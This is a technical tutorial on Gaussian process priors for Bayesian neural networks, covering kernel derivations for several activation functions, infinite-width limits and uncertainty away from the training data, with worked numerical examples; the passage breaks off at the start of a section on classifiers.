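# Gaussian process priors and kernel choice for Bayesian neural networks

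## Weights, functions and Gaussian processes

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single fixed value for each. It makes each prediction by averaging the outputs from many weight settings, and the spread of those outputs measures how uncertain the prediction is. Engineers and scientists want this measure when data are scarce or noisy and a wrong answer has serious consequences.

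A neural network is a function built in layers. In the standard description, given in *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023), each unit takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, usually adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation function. The number of units in a layer is its width. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error on the data, and ends with a single set of weight values.

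### Averaging over weights

Let w stand for all the weights and biases together, f(x; w) for the function they produce, and D for a set of n observed inputs and outputs. Bayes' theorem turns a distribution over w from before the data into one from after:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D)

The factor p(w) is the weight prior. Most work makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean zero. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability of the observed outputs if w were the right weights. In regression, where the outputs are continuous numbers, the usual assumption is that each output equals f(x; w) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², so the likelihood drops as the squared misfit grows. Dividing by the marginal likelihood p(D), which is the likelihood averaged over the prior, makes the result a proper distribution, the posterior p(w | D). To predict the output y at a new input x, one averages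 over it:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude approximation to this integral that puts all the posterior mass on one weight setting. The approximation loses little if the data single out one function. But a network with millions of weights trained on thousands of data points can usually fit them with many functions that disagree elsewhere, so the posterior average can give quite different predictions from a single weight setting.

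The prior affects the posterior most where the data are weak. Rasmussen and Williams (2006) show this with a straight line in the chapter *Regression* of *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. They put independent standard Gaussian priors on the intercept and the slope and condition on three noisy points. The points determine the slope fairly well, so its posterior stays close to the best fit, but they determine the intercept less well, so the prior pulls it towards zero.

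The prior can strongly influence the posterior when a model has very many parameters. Under certain conditions, a theorem guarantees that enough data will make the prior's influence negligible, but many applications don't meet those conditions, as Fortuin (2021) points out in *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning*.

### Noise and epistemic uncertainty

Two different things widen the error bars on a prediction. One is noise in the data, also called aleatoric uncertainty: repeated measurements at the same input would still scatter. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which function is right. Under the Gaussian noise model the two simply add:

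variance of y = σ² + variance of f(x; w) over the posterior

Many authors define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition contradicts the field's standard measure of epistemic uncertainty unless one also says where the data come from. The proof uses an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1. All the training data are at 0, where the labels are fair coin flips. The label at 1 equals a hidden bit that has no effect at 0, so more observations at 0 give no information about it, while a single observation at 1 determines it. In a noisy version where a small fraction η of the training inputs are at 1, the uncertainty eventually shrinks, but the number of observations needed grows as 1/η.

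The split also depends on the model. Variation that one model treats as irreducible noise may have structure that a richer model can capture (*Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, 2026).

### From weights to functions

The right value for a single weight in a neural network is hard to judge in advance, because the weight's effect depends on all the others. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weights but not the function. Neal (1994), who did the founding work on wide Bayesian networks, wrote that the prior over weights "lacks any direct meaning" and that what matters is the prior it implies over functions.

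The default standard Gaussian prior is less neutral than it looks. Fortuin warns that in many dimensions it forces the weights onto a thin spherical shell. With a million independent standard Gaussian weights, the length of the weight vector is almost always within two or three units of 1,000, which few people who choose this prior intend to assume.

A prior over functions is easier to judge than a prior over weights. Drawing sets of weights from the prior and plotting the function each set produces gives a sample from the function prior. The lecture slides *Gaussian Processes* (Wilson, 2026) do this for the line f(x) = w₀ + w₁x with standard Gaussian weights. The variance of f(x) is 1 + x², so at x = 10 the standard deviation is about 10 and plausible values run from roughly −20 to 20. Someone modelling a temperature or a dose can tell at once whether that range is sensible. The plots also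 show a stronger assumption, that every sampled function is a straight line, so no amount of data will let the model fit a curve.

Wilson and Izmailov distinguish two properties of a prior that such a plot shows. Its support is the range of functions it allows at all, and its inductive bias is how it spreads probability among them. They recommend wide support, with most of the probability on functions that seem believable.

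It is less clear how badly the default weight priors perform in practice. Bayesian networks often predict better after "tempering", which raises the posterior to a power greater than one to make it more concentrated. Fortuin (2021) counted this as evidence of a poor prior. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, point to another explanation, a likelihood that overstates the noise in the labels. They add that a network's architecture already builds useful properties into the function prior, whatever the weights. A convolutional network, for instance, treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears in an image. Better predictions after tempering are therefore only weak evidence about the weight prior.

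### Gaussian processes and kernels

A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Its mean function and kernel specify it completely. The mean function m(x) is the average value at each input, and modellers usually set it to zero. The kernel k(x, x') is the covariance between the values at x and x'. To plot a sample, one picks a few hundred inputs, evaluates the kernel at every pair to form a covariance matrix, and draws one Gaussian vector with that covariance.

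A function of two inputs can serve as a kernel only if the matrix it produces is positive semidefinite for every set of inputs. This means that no weighted sum of function values can have a negative variance.

Weights and functions are two views of the same model whenever the output is linear in the weights. Take f(x) = φ(x)ᵀw, where φ(x) is a list of fixed features of the input and w is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Then f is a Gaussian process with kernel

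k(x, x') = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x')

For Wilson's line, the features are 1 and x, and the kernel is 1 + xx'. In the weight-space view, one computes a posterior over w and averages over it. In the function-space view, one works directly with the kernel. The predictions are identical, but the weight-space view requires inverting a matrix as large as the number of features, while the function-space view requires inverting one as large as the number of data points and so allows infinitely many features. A neural network's features have weights of their own, so the correspondence is not exact at finite width, though Neal showed that a Gaussian process arises in the limit of infinitely many hidden units.

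The most widely used kernel is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, also called the squared exponential:

k(x, x') = s² exp(−‖x − x'‖² / 2ℓ²)

Here ‖x − x'‖ is the distance between the inputs, s² is the variance and ℓ is the length scale. The variance sets how far the sampled functions spread around the mean. At any single input, about 95% of them lie within 2s of the mean.

The length scale ℓ sets how far the input must move before the function value can change much, so sampled functions are wiggly when ℓ is short and nearly flat when it is long. Function values at inputs one, two and three length scales apart have correlations of 0.61, 0.14 and 0.01. In one dimension, Rasmussen and Williams give the average rate at which a sampled function crosses zero going upwards as 1/(2πℓ). On an interval of length 10, that is about 1.6 upward crossings for ℓ = 1 and about 5.3 for ℓ = 0.3.

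Samples from this prior are also extremely smooth, with derivatives of every order, which some statisticians consider unrealistic for physical processes. Wilson and Izmailov think the RBF kernel usefully combines very wide support with a bias towards simple functions.

The RBF kernel is stationary, meaning that it depends on the inputs only through their difference x − x'. Shifting both inputs by the same amount leaves the covariance unchanged, so the prior has the same variance and wiggliness everywhere. The kernel is also isotropic, because it depends only on the distance between the inputs and not on the direction. The line's kernel 1 + xx' is not stationary, and its variance grows without limit away from zero.

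### The posterior, term by term

With Gaussian noise, conditioning a Gaussian process on data needs only linear algebra. Let y be the list of n observed outputs, K the n × n matrix of kernel values between the training inputs, I the identity matrix, and c the list of kernel values between a new input x and each training input. For a prior with mean zero, the posterior at x is Gaussian with

mean = cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

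variance = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ c

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the observed outputs. The list c gives most weight to training points that covary strongly with x. The inverse matrix corrects for noise, which makes each observation count for less, and for redundancy, since two observations at nearly the same input carry little more information than one. If the prior mean is a function m instead of zero, one subtracts its values from the observations and adds m(x) back to the result.

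The posterior variance is the prior variance k(x, x) minus a reduction due to the data. The reduction is never negative, so for a fixed kernel an extra observation can only lower the variance or leave it unchanged. This variance covers only epistemic uncertainty, and the variance of a new measurement also includes the noise variance σ².

To illustrate the formulas, suppose s² = 1, σ² = 0.1, and we have a single observation of 1.

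| Distance from the observation, in length scales | Covariance with the observed point | Posterior mean | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

Three length scales from the measurement, the prediction is almost the same as the prior. The variance formula does not include the observed outputs y. If the measurement had been 5 instead of 1, every mean in the table would be five times as large, but the variances would be the same. Surprising data therefore widen the error bars only if they change the kernel's settings.

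Those settings matter a great deal, as an experiment in *Regression* shows. Rasmussen and Williams generated data from an RBF process with ℓ = 1, s = 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then imposed wrong length scales and refitted s and the noise. With ℓ = 0.3 the estimated noise fell to 0.00005, so the function had to swing sharply to pass through two neighbouring points that differed because of noise, and the error bars grew quickly between observations. With ℓ = 3 the noise estimate rose to 0.89 and the fitted curve varied slowly. The same points can therefore be explained almost entirely as signal or mostly as noise, depending on the length scale. The marginal likelihood clearly favoured the true settings.

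Sometimes no data from the training region can correct the kernel. Young considers two kernels that agree wherever there are training data and differ in amplitude at the point of interest. Further observations from the training region never help to decide between them, and each one slightly raises the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty at that point.

### Which prior, and how to give it to a network

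One reason to use a neural network instead of a Gaussian process is that exact inference in a Gaussian process takes a number of steps that grows with the cube of the number of data points. In 2006 Rasmussen and Williams had 44,484 training examples from a robot arm, so they used an approximation built from 4,096 of them. This reason has weakened, as Wilson's slides describe exact Gaussian processes on millions of points in minutes using graphics processors. The other reason is that a network learns its own features. An RBF kernel on raw inputs compares two photographs pixel by pixel, which is a poor guide to whether they show the same thing.

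Anyone who wants a Bayesian neural network with a particular function prior has to decide which prior to aim for and how to get the network to have it. Alberts and Bilionis (2025), in *Bayesian neural networks with interpretable priors from Mercer kernels*, survey several ways to do the latter. One is to tune the weight prior until the network's functions resemble draws from a chosen Gaussian process, though these methods tend to tie the user to one inference algorithm and to need some of the training data in advance. Another is to change the architecture, which works case by case. Their own method computes a joint distribution over the weights from the kernel. *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations* (2025) adjusts the activation function instead, and reports faithful function priors from a single wide hidden layer.

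Another option is to drop the weight prior and impose the Gaussian process during training. The software library *laplax* (2025) includes a method of this sort. Papamarkou and colleagues caution that working directly with functions creates other problems, including training objectives that are not always well defined and, in some cases, the heavy Gaussian process computations that the network was meant to avoid.

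## Working out the function prior that a weight prior implies

Changing a network's function prior requires knowing which one its weight prior already implies. For a very wide network, this can be calculated. *Priors for Infinite Networks* (Neal, 1996) showed that the function prior of a network with one hidden layer tends to a Gaussian process as the number of hidden units grows.

### The limit for one hidden layer

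A network with H hidden units and one output computes

f(x) = b + v₁h₁(x) + v₂h₂(x) + … + v_H h_H(x)

where h_j(x) is the output of hidden unit j, v_j is the weight from that unit to the network's output, and b is a bias. Under the weight prior all the weights are independent with mean zero. The bias is Gaussian with variance σ_b², each output weight has variance σ_w²/H, and the incoming weights of every hidden unit come from the same distribution.

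The mean of f(x) is zero, because each v_j has mean zero and is independent of h_j(x). For the covariance, multiply f(x) by f(x') and average over the prior. The product contains a term v_i v_j h_i(x) h_j(x') for every pair of hidden units. If i and j differ, the term averages to zero, because v_i and v_j are independent. If they are the same unit, it averages to (σ_w²/H) E[h(x)h(x')], and there are H such terms. So H cancels, leaving

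k(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(x) h(x')]

The expectation is over the incoming weights of a single hidden unit. The function values at two inputs have a large covariance when a randomly drawn unit tends to respond to both.

The Gaussian shape comes from the central limit theorem. For any finite list of inputs, the vector of network outputs is, apart from the bias, a sum of H independent and identically distributed random vectors, one per hidden unit. As H grows, this sum becomes jointly Gaussian, provided the variances are finite. Since this holds for every finite list of inputs, the limit is a Gaussian process by definition.

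Antognini (2019), in *Finite size corrections for neural network Gaussian processes*, points out that the covariance formula is the same for finite and infinite networks, so adding units changes only the shape of the distribution, not its covariance.

The output weights need not be Gaussian either. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves (2026), in *From Shallow Bayesian Neural Networks to Gaussian Processes*, prove convergence for independent, mean-zero weights with finite variances, as long as E[h(x)²] is finite. Uniform output weights therefore give the same limiting process as Gaussian ones with the same variance. The distribution of the incoming weights does matter, because it determines the expectation in the kernel. Neal found that the sampled functions may be smooth or as jagged as Brownian motion, depending on that distribution and the activation function.

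### Sigmoidal and Gaussian hidden units

Neal's proof leaves the kernel as an expectation. Williams evaluated this expectation for two kinds of hidden unit in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996), so the Gaussian process formulas could be used to make exact predictions from an infinite network.

One kind is sigmoidal. Its activation function is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that closely resembles tanh after rescaling. Write x̃ for the input with a 1 added in front to multiply the bias, and Σ for the covariance matrix of the unit's Gaussian incoming weights. Then

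E[h(x) h(x')] = (2/π) arcsin( 2x̃ᵀΣx̃' / √((1 + 2x̃ᵀΣx̃)(1 + 2x̃'ᵀΣx̃')) )

To derive this, Williams multiplies the argument of the first erf by a dummy parameter and differentiates with respect to it. This turns the erf into a Gaussian, which makes the integral easy, and the result is the derivative of an arcsine.

This kernel is not stationary, because centring the weights on zero makes the prior treat the origin differently from other points. For a single input, with a bias standard deviation of 2 and a weight standard deviation of 10, the formula gives a variance of 0.70 at x = 0 and 0.94 at x = 1, with a covariance of 0.12 between the two points.

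The other kind of unit is a Gaussian bump with its own centre u and a width r common to all units:

h(x) = exp(−‖x − u‖² / 2r²)

The prior puts the centres at random, with each coordinate of u Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation τ. To find the kernel, multiply the bump at x by the bump at x' and by the density of u, and integrate over u. Apart from a constant, the integrand is the exponential of −1/2 times

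‖x − u‖²/r² + ‖x' − u‖²/r² + ‖u‖²/τ²

Everything here is quadratic in u, so one can complete the square. With A = 2/r² + 1/τ², the sum equals

A ‖u − (x + x')/(Ar²)‖² + (‖x‖² + ‖x'‖²)/r² − ‖x + x'‖²/(Ar⁴)

The first term is a Gaussian in u, which integrates to a constant. In the last term, replace ‖x + x'‖² by 2‖x‖² + 2‖x'‖² − ‖x − x'‖² and collect what depends on the distance between the inputs. The result is

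E[h(x) h(x')] = C · exp(−‖x − x'‖²/2ℓ²) · exp(−‖x‖²/2m²) · exp(−‖x'‖²/2m²)

with ℓ² = 2r² + r⁴/τ², m² = 2τ² + r², and C = (1 + 2τ²/r²)^(−d/2) for d inputs. The factor with ℓ is an RBF kernel. The two factors with m form an envelope that fades away from the origin, so the whole is a locally stationary kernel. If m is much larger than the region that holds the data, Williams notes, predictions are almost the same as with the RBF part alone.

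The envelope disappears only as the centres' standard deviation τ goes to infinity, which leaves a pure RBF kernel proportional to exp(−‖x − x'‖²/4r²), with length scale √2 r. But C also goes to zero, because the bumps spread so thinly that hardly any lie near a given input. To keep the prior variance fixed, σ_w² has to grow as 1/C. This table shows how fast σ_w² grows for bumps of width r = 1 and a prior variance of 1 at the origin, ignoring the bias.

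| Standard deviation of the centres, τ | Length scale ℓ | Envelope width m | σ_w² needed with 1 input | σ_w² needed with 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.7 | 243 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 14.2 | 14 | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| 100 | 1.41 | 141 | 141 | 3 × 10²¹ |

In a footnote, Williams observes that the pure RBF kernel requires σ_w² to become infinite, so that the central limit theorem no longer holds and the process is not Gaussian. The theorem needs a sum of many small contributions, but here almost every unit contributes nothing at a given input, and the few nearby ones have enormous weights. Convergence to a Gaussian slows well before σ_w² becomes infinite. With Gaussian output weights and τ = 10, bringing the output at the origin close to Gaussian takes a few hundred units with one input dimension and hundreds of billions with ten. A network of Gaussian bumps can approximate an RBF prior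 over a bounded region in low dimensions, but it is a poor way to get one in high dimensions.

### The ReLU kernel, computed by hand

The rectified linear unit (ReLU) returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Its kernel has a closed form, the arc-cosine kernel. Lee, Bahri and colleagues write it with separate variances for weights and biases in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (2017).

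Let each incoming weight have variance σ_w²/d, where d is the number of inputs, and each bias variance σ_b². The weighted sum that enters a hidden unit is then Gaussian, and its covariance between two inputs is

k₀(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² (x · x')/d

This covariance defines an angle θ, with cos θ = k₀(x, x') / √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x', x')). The kernel of the network's output is

k₁(x, x') = σ_b² + (σ_w²/2π) √(k₀(x, x) k₀(x', x')) [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ]

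For an example, take the inputs x = (1, 0) and x' = (0, 1), with σ_w² = 2 and σ_b² = 1.

1. The two inputs are orthogonal, so x · x' = 0 and k₀(x, x') = 1. Each has squared length 1, so k₀(x, x) = k₀(x', x') = 1 + 2 × 1/2 = 2.
2. cos θ = 1/2, so θ = π/3, or 60 degrees. The bias has reduced the angle from the 90 degrees between the raw inputs, because it adds the same amount to the weighted sum at both.
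3. The bracket is sin 60° + (2π/3)(1/2) = 0.866 + 1.047 = 1.913.
4. k₁(x, x') = 1 + (2/2π) × 2 × 1.913 = 2.218.
5. For an input with itself, θ = 0 and the bracket is π, so k₁(x, x) = 1 + (2/2π) × 2 × π = 3.

Under this prior the output at each input has a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7, and the two outputs have a correlation of 2.218/3 = 0.74.

The ReLU formula belongs to a family of kernels that *Unsupervised MKL in Multi-layer Kernel Machines* (2021) gives as (1/π) ‖x‖ⁿ ‖y‖ⁿ J_n(θ). The ReLU has degree n = 1, and J₁ is the bracket above. Hidden units that jump from 0 to 1 have degree n = 0 and J₀ = π − θ, so their kernel depends only on the angle θ.

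### Deeper networks, one layer at a time

Neal had suggested that deeper networks might have a similar limit, and Lee and colleagues derived it. Suppose the weighted sums entering one layer already follow a Gaussian process, independently for each unit. The units in that layer then have independent outputs, the next layer adds up many of them, and the central limit theorem applies again. The kernel of layer l follows from that of layer l − 1:

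k_l(x, x') = σ_b² + σ_w² E[h(z) h(z')]

Here h is the activation function, and z and z' are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, variances k_{l−1}(x, x) and k_{l−1}(x', x'), and covariance k_{l−1}(x, x'). Each step uses only these three numbers, so it doesn't require integrating over the weights.

The derivation takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. According to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023), letting all the widths grow together gives the same kernel. The lectures also cover residual and convolutional networks. A residual connection that adds γ times the previous layer's values to the next layer adds γ² k_{l−1}(x, x') to the kernel. For convolutional networks, the kernel depends on how the last layer is built. If the output layer has a separate weight for each image location, the kernel compares each location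 in one image only with the same location in the other. Averaging over locations before the output layer also brings in the covariances between different locations.

In the same example, the two inputs had a correlation of 0.50 in the weighted sums entering the first hidden layer. The correlation rises to 0.74 after one hidden layer, 0.83 after two and 0.88 after three, while the variance rises from 2 to 3, 4 and 5. As the depth of a ReLU network goes to infinity, the function values at all inputs of the same length become perfectly correlated, so every function in the prior is constant over any sphere centered at the origin.

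Tsuchida, Pearce and colleagues (2020) show the effect in *Avoiding Kernel Fixed Points* on a small regression problem, a noisy sine wave around a circle, using kernels for networks of 1 to 64 layers. The deep ReLU kernels underfitted the wave. The kernels of the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), a smooth relative of the ReLU, do not collapse in this way, but they overfitted the wave.

With tanh units, the effect of depth depends on the weight variance σ_w² and the bias variance σ_b². Lee and colleagues explain that different inputs become alike with depth if the biases dominate, while even similar inputs become dissimilar if the weights dominate. In their 2017 image-classification tests, the Gaussian process was accurate near the boundary between these regimes and poor far from it. Someone who picks the variances for a deep network out of habit may therefore choose a prior from which almost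 nothing can be learned.

### Activations without a closed form

Closed forms exist for several other activation functions. Tsuchida and colleagues derived one for the GELU that uses only ordinary and inverse trigonometric functions, and checked it against random networks with 3,000 units per layer. Their formula for the exponential linear unit can be numerically unstable with many data points. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves replace tanh(z) with erf(√π z/2), which has the same slope at zero, and then use Williams's arcsine formula.

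For any other activation function, one can estimate the expectation by Monte Carlo. In the ReLU example, z and z' each have variance 2 and covariance 1. One draws two independent standard Gaussian numbers g₁ and g₂ and sets z = 1.414 g₁ and z' = 0.707 g₁ + 1.225 g₂. One then applies the activation function to both, multiplies the results, and averages over many such pairs. The exact answer is 0.609, and the standard error of the estimate is about 1.57 divided by the square root of the number of pairs. Ten thousand pairs give a standard error of about 0.016, and a million give about 0.0016.

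Estimating each entry of a covariance matrix from separate draws can produce a matrix that is not positive semidefinite, and the Gaussian process formulas then fail. Drawing M sets of incoming weights once and using them for all the inputs is safer. If the n × M matrix F holds the outputs of these M units at n inputs, the estimate is σ_b² + (σ_w²/M) F Fᵀ, which is always positive semidefinite. This is also the exact kernel of a network with M fixed hidden units and random output weights, so without a bias the matrix is singular when M < n.

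Lee and colleagues avoid random error by computing the two-dimensional integral on a grid of variances and correlations, storing the results in a table, and interpolating from it at every layer. This takes little compute because they first rescale all inputs to the same length, so all inputs have the same variance at a given layer.

If separate blocks of hidden units use different activation functions and have independent output weights, the cross terms vanish and the kernel is a weighted sum of the individual kernels. Antunes de Araújo and Gonçalves mix tanh, sigmoid, ReLU and leaky ReLU kernels this way, but warn that limited data may not distinguish one mixture from another. According to Tsuchida and colleagues, Meronen, Irwanto and Solin (2020) started instead from the Matérn family of stationary kernels and found activation functions that produce it.

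### Weight priors that break the limit

The most common departure from these assumptions is a prior with unscaled variance. If every weight has a standard Gaussian prior whatever the width, each extra hidden unit adds to the variance of the output. In a ReLU network with 1,000 units per layer and an input vector of length 1, the standard deviation of the output is about 32 with one hidden layer and about 700 with two. These values are implausibly large for a target variable rescaled to have standard deviation 1. Dividing the weight variance by the width of the layer fixes the problem.

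Random hyperparameters that all the weights share cause a different failure. Williams points out that if the output weights share a variance drawn from an inverse gamma distribution, a common choice for an unknown variance, they follow a joint t-distribution and are no longer independent, so the central limit argument does not apply. The kernel remains useful, because for each value of the shared variance the limit is still a Gaussian process. Tsuchida and colleagues describe the result as a Gaussian process with a further layer of inference over the hyperparameters. A random overall variance can be an advantage, because surprisingly large observations make large variances more probable and so widen the error bars, which cannot happen with a fixed kernel. If each weight instead has its own independently drawn variance, the weights remain independent and the ordinary limit holds, provided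 the resulting weights have finite variance.

Weights with infinite variance lead to another kind of process. The Gaussian is one of the stable distributions, which keep their shape under addition. All the others, such as the Cauchy, have infinite variance. Neal noted in 1994 that infinite-variance priors have quite different effects. Favaro, Fortini and Peluchetti (2020), in *Stable behaviour of infinitely wide deep neural networks*, proved that deep networks with stable weights tend to a stable process as their width grows, and computed its parameters layer by layer. *α-Stable convergence of heavy-tailed infinitely-wide neural networks* (2021) extends this result to other weight distributions with similarly heavy tails.

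In a network whose weights have infinite variance, a few units have weights so large that they shape the whole function, however wide the network is. Such networks can suit functions with sudden jumps, and *Wide stable neural networks* (2024) describes their earlier use as priors for recovering signals with sharp edges. Conditioning on a random positive scale at each layer makes the limit Gaussian, according to *Deep Kernel Posterior Learning under Infinite Variance Prior Weights* (2024), so kernel methods still apply if one also averages over those scales. Some heavy-tailed priors have finite variance, such as a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, and a very wide network with such weights still tends to a Gaussian process.

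### How wide is wide enough

If the output weights are Gaussian, a finite network of width H is exactly a Gaussian process once its hidden weights are fixed. Its prior is therefore a mixture of Gaussian processes whose kernels vary around the infinite-width kernel with variance proportional to 1/H.

Antognini simulated 100 million random ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and recorded their outputs at a single input. The distribution of outputs deviated slightly from a Gaussian, and the deviation had the predicted form. In further simulations with H = 8 to 148 hidden units, the deviation shrank approximately as 1/H.

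But agreement at one input is a weak requirement. Williams generated data from the Gaussian process for sigmoidal units, with one input and the same weight settings as above, and compared its predictions with those of finite networks. The networks usually needed hundreds of hidden units to perform similarly, although ten were sometimes enough. The weight prior may explain this. Each hidden unit is a steep step, and only about one in eight has its step more than 1 away from the origin, where about a third of the test inputs lay. A network with ten units typically has one step in that region, so its functions are nearly flat where the Gaussian process still varies.

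Recent theorems bound the error. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, allows non-Gaussian weights with enough finite moments and finds an error of order 1/√H at any fixed set of inputs, under some conditions on the activation function and the limiting covariance. The result also covers networks whose depth grows with their width, provided the depth grows no faster than the cube root of log₂ H, which is about 2.7 for a width of a million. Celli notes that this condition is stricter than necessary in some cases.

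Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence*, study how the error depends on the number of inputs. They pair random networks with draws from the Gaussian process as closely as possible and measure the remaining gap. For polynomial activation functions and one hidden layer of width H, their bound on the total gap at n inputs is of order √(n/H), which is informative only when H is much larger than n. The average gap per input is of order 1/√H regardless of n, and the same rate holds for the largest gap anywhere in a bounded region. The function prior of a moderately wide network can therefore look like the Gaussian process everywhere on a plot, while small errors at thousands of inputs add up to a noticeably different joint distribution.

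### Feature learning

The limiting kernel depends only on the architecture and the weight prior. Data change which functions are probable but not the kernel, so the correlation it gives two inputs is the same before and after training. In a finite network, the hidden units can adapt to the task, which is called feature learning, and their representations of inputs that need the same answer can become more similar.

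Early evidence suggested that this mattered little. In 2017, Lee and colleagues compared the best Gaussian processes with the best trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With 45,000 training images, the Gaussian process reached 55.7% accuracy and the trained network 53.1%. But the networks were fully connected and treated an image as an unordered list of pixels, so the result is weak evidence about architectures that are good at learning image features.

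How much the data changes the kernel depends on the number of training points relative to the network's width. In *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*, Hanin and Jiang (2026) find that for networks with L hidden layers of width N and P training points, the ratio LP/N acts as an effective depth. To first order in this ratio, the network's posterior predictions are those of a kernel method whose kernel depends on the training data. A network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and 10,000 training points has a ratio of 30, which is large. The analysis assumes fewer training points than input dimensions and activation functions that become nearly linear as the network grows, so the ratio is only a rough guide for ordinary networks.

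Papagiannouli, Trevisan and Zito (2026), in *Beyond NNGP*, strengthen the likelihood in proportion to the width, so that the data do not lose influence as the network grows. The posterior then concentrates on the kernel that minimises a sum of two terms. One is large for kernels that random weights rarely produce, and the other is large for kernels that make the observed outputs improbable. Unless all the observed outputs are zero, this kernel differs from the one in Neal's limit. In their experiments with one hidden layer, the theory accurately described moderately wide networks, including their departures from the Gaussian process predictions.

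These results are consistent with the derivation at the start of this section, which holds the data fixed while the width grows. But after a network whose weight prior implies an RBF kernel is trained on a large dataset, the similarity it computes between inputs may differ from that kernel's.

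## Checking what the prior does far from the training data

A function prior can look sensible near the data and still make a network confident about inputs unlike its training data. For a Gaussian process, this is easy to check from the posterior variance formula. If the covariance between a new input and the training inputs fades with distance while the prior variance stays constant, predictions far from the data return to the prior mean and variance, which is called reversion to the prior. If the covariance doesn't fade, observations also reduce uncertainty far away. If the prior variance itself fades with distance, predictions far from the data have little uncertainty.

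### One observation under four priors

Take a single observation at x = 1 with noise variance 0.01. The posterior variance at any other input is then

k(x, x) − k(x, 1)² / (k(1, 1) + 0.01)

For the RBF kernel with s² = 1 and ℓ = 1, the posterior variance after one observation with noise variance 0.01 is 1 − exp(−d²)/1.01, where d is the distance from the observation. The variance is 0.0099 at the observed point, 0.64 at distance 1, 0.98 at distance 2 and 0.9999 at distance 3.

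An infinitely wide ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases behaves differently. If the incoming weights have variance 1 and the output weights have total variance 2, the ReLU formula gives the kernel xx' for two inputs on the same side of zero, and 0 for inputs on opposite sides. Every function in this prior is a straight line through the origin on each side of zero, and the two slopes are random and independent. The observation at x = 1 almost fixes the slope on the positive side, so the posterior variance there is 0.0099x², about 1% of the prior variance x², however large x is. On the negative side the variance stays at x².

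The third prior uses hidden units that are Gaussian bumps of width 1, with centres drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation 3. Its kernel is locally stationary, an RBF factor with length scale 1.45 multiplied by an envelope of width 4.4. At x = 10 the prior standard deviation is exp(−100/38), or about 7%, of its value at 0, because hardly any bumps lie that far out. Under this prior the function is almost certainly close to zero there, though no data support this.

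With sigmoidal units, nearly every unit is close to −1 or +1 far from the origin, so the sampled functions flatten into constants. Williams showed that the covariance there depends only on the angle θ between the two inputs, as 1 − 2θ/π. When the input is one-dimensional, θ is either 0 or π, so function values far out on the same side are perfectly correlated and those on opposite sides are perfectly anti-correlated.

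The table gives the posterior variance under the four priors. The output weights of the Gaussian units are scaled to give a prior variance of 1 at the origin. The sigmoidal units have the same settings as in the earlier example (bias standard deviation 2, weight standard deviation 10).

| Input x | RBF kernel | ReLU units, no biases | Gaussian units | Sigmoidal units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
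| 1 (observed) | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.040 | 0.31 | 0.074 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.089 | 0.53 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.18 |

The posterior variance under the sigmoidal prior levels off at 0.21 in both directions, compared with a prior variance of 1. One measurement at x = 1 therefore removes about four fifths of the variance at x = −1,000.

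The RBF and ReLU predictions differ greatly at x = 10, even though their columns nearly agree there. If the observed value was 2, the posterior mean at x = 10 is 0 for RBF and 19.8 for ReLU, with a standard deviation of about 1 for both. The ReLU prediction extends a line from one point to ten times the distance, with a standard deviation of only about 5% of the mean. A check of the prior therefore needs to compare the posterior mean with the posterior standard deviation, not just look at the variance.

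Adding biases makes the ReLU result less extreme. If the hidden units have biases of variance 1, the observation leaves about 43% of the prior variance at large positive x and nearly all of it at large negative x. The Gaussian units do better if their centres are spread more widely. When the centres have a standard deviation of 30 instead of 3, the prior standard deviation at x = 10 is 97% of its value at 0, but the network then needs many more units to cover the wider region.

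Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021), in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*, plotted one-dimensional regressions for these families of kernels and saw the same patterns. The ReLU model continued the local trend of the data, the step and sigmoidal models flattened out, and the uncertainty of the locally stationary models dropped to zero far from the training points. They note that one reason for accepting the envelope is the assumption that all inputs, in training and in use, come from a Gaussian around the origin. Anyone who wants the model to flag unusual inputs can't rely on that assumption.

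### From function values to class probabilities

In a classifier with two classes, the network's output f(x) is a logit, which the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−f)) turns into a probability. A Bayesian prediction averages this probability over the posterior. The average has no closed form, even if f(x) is Gaussian with mean m and variance v, but there is a good approximation:

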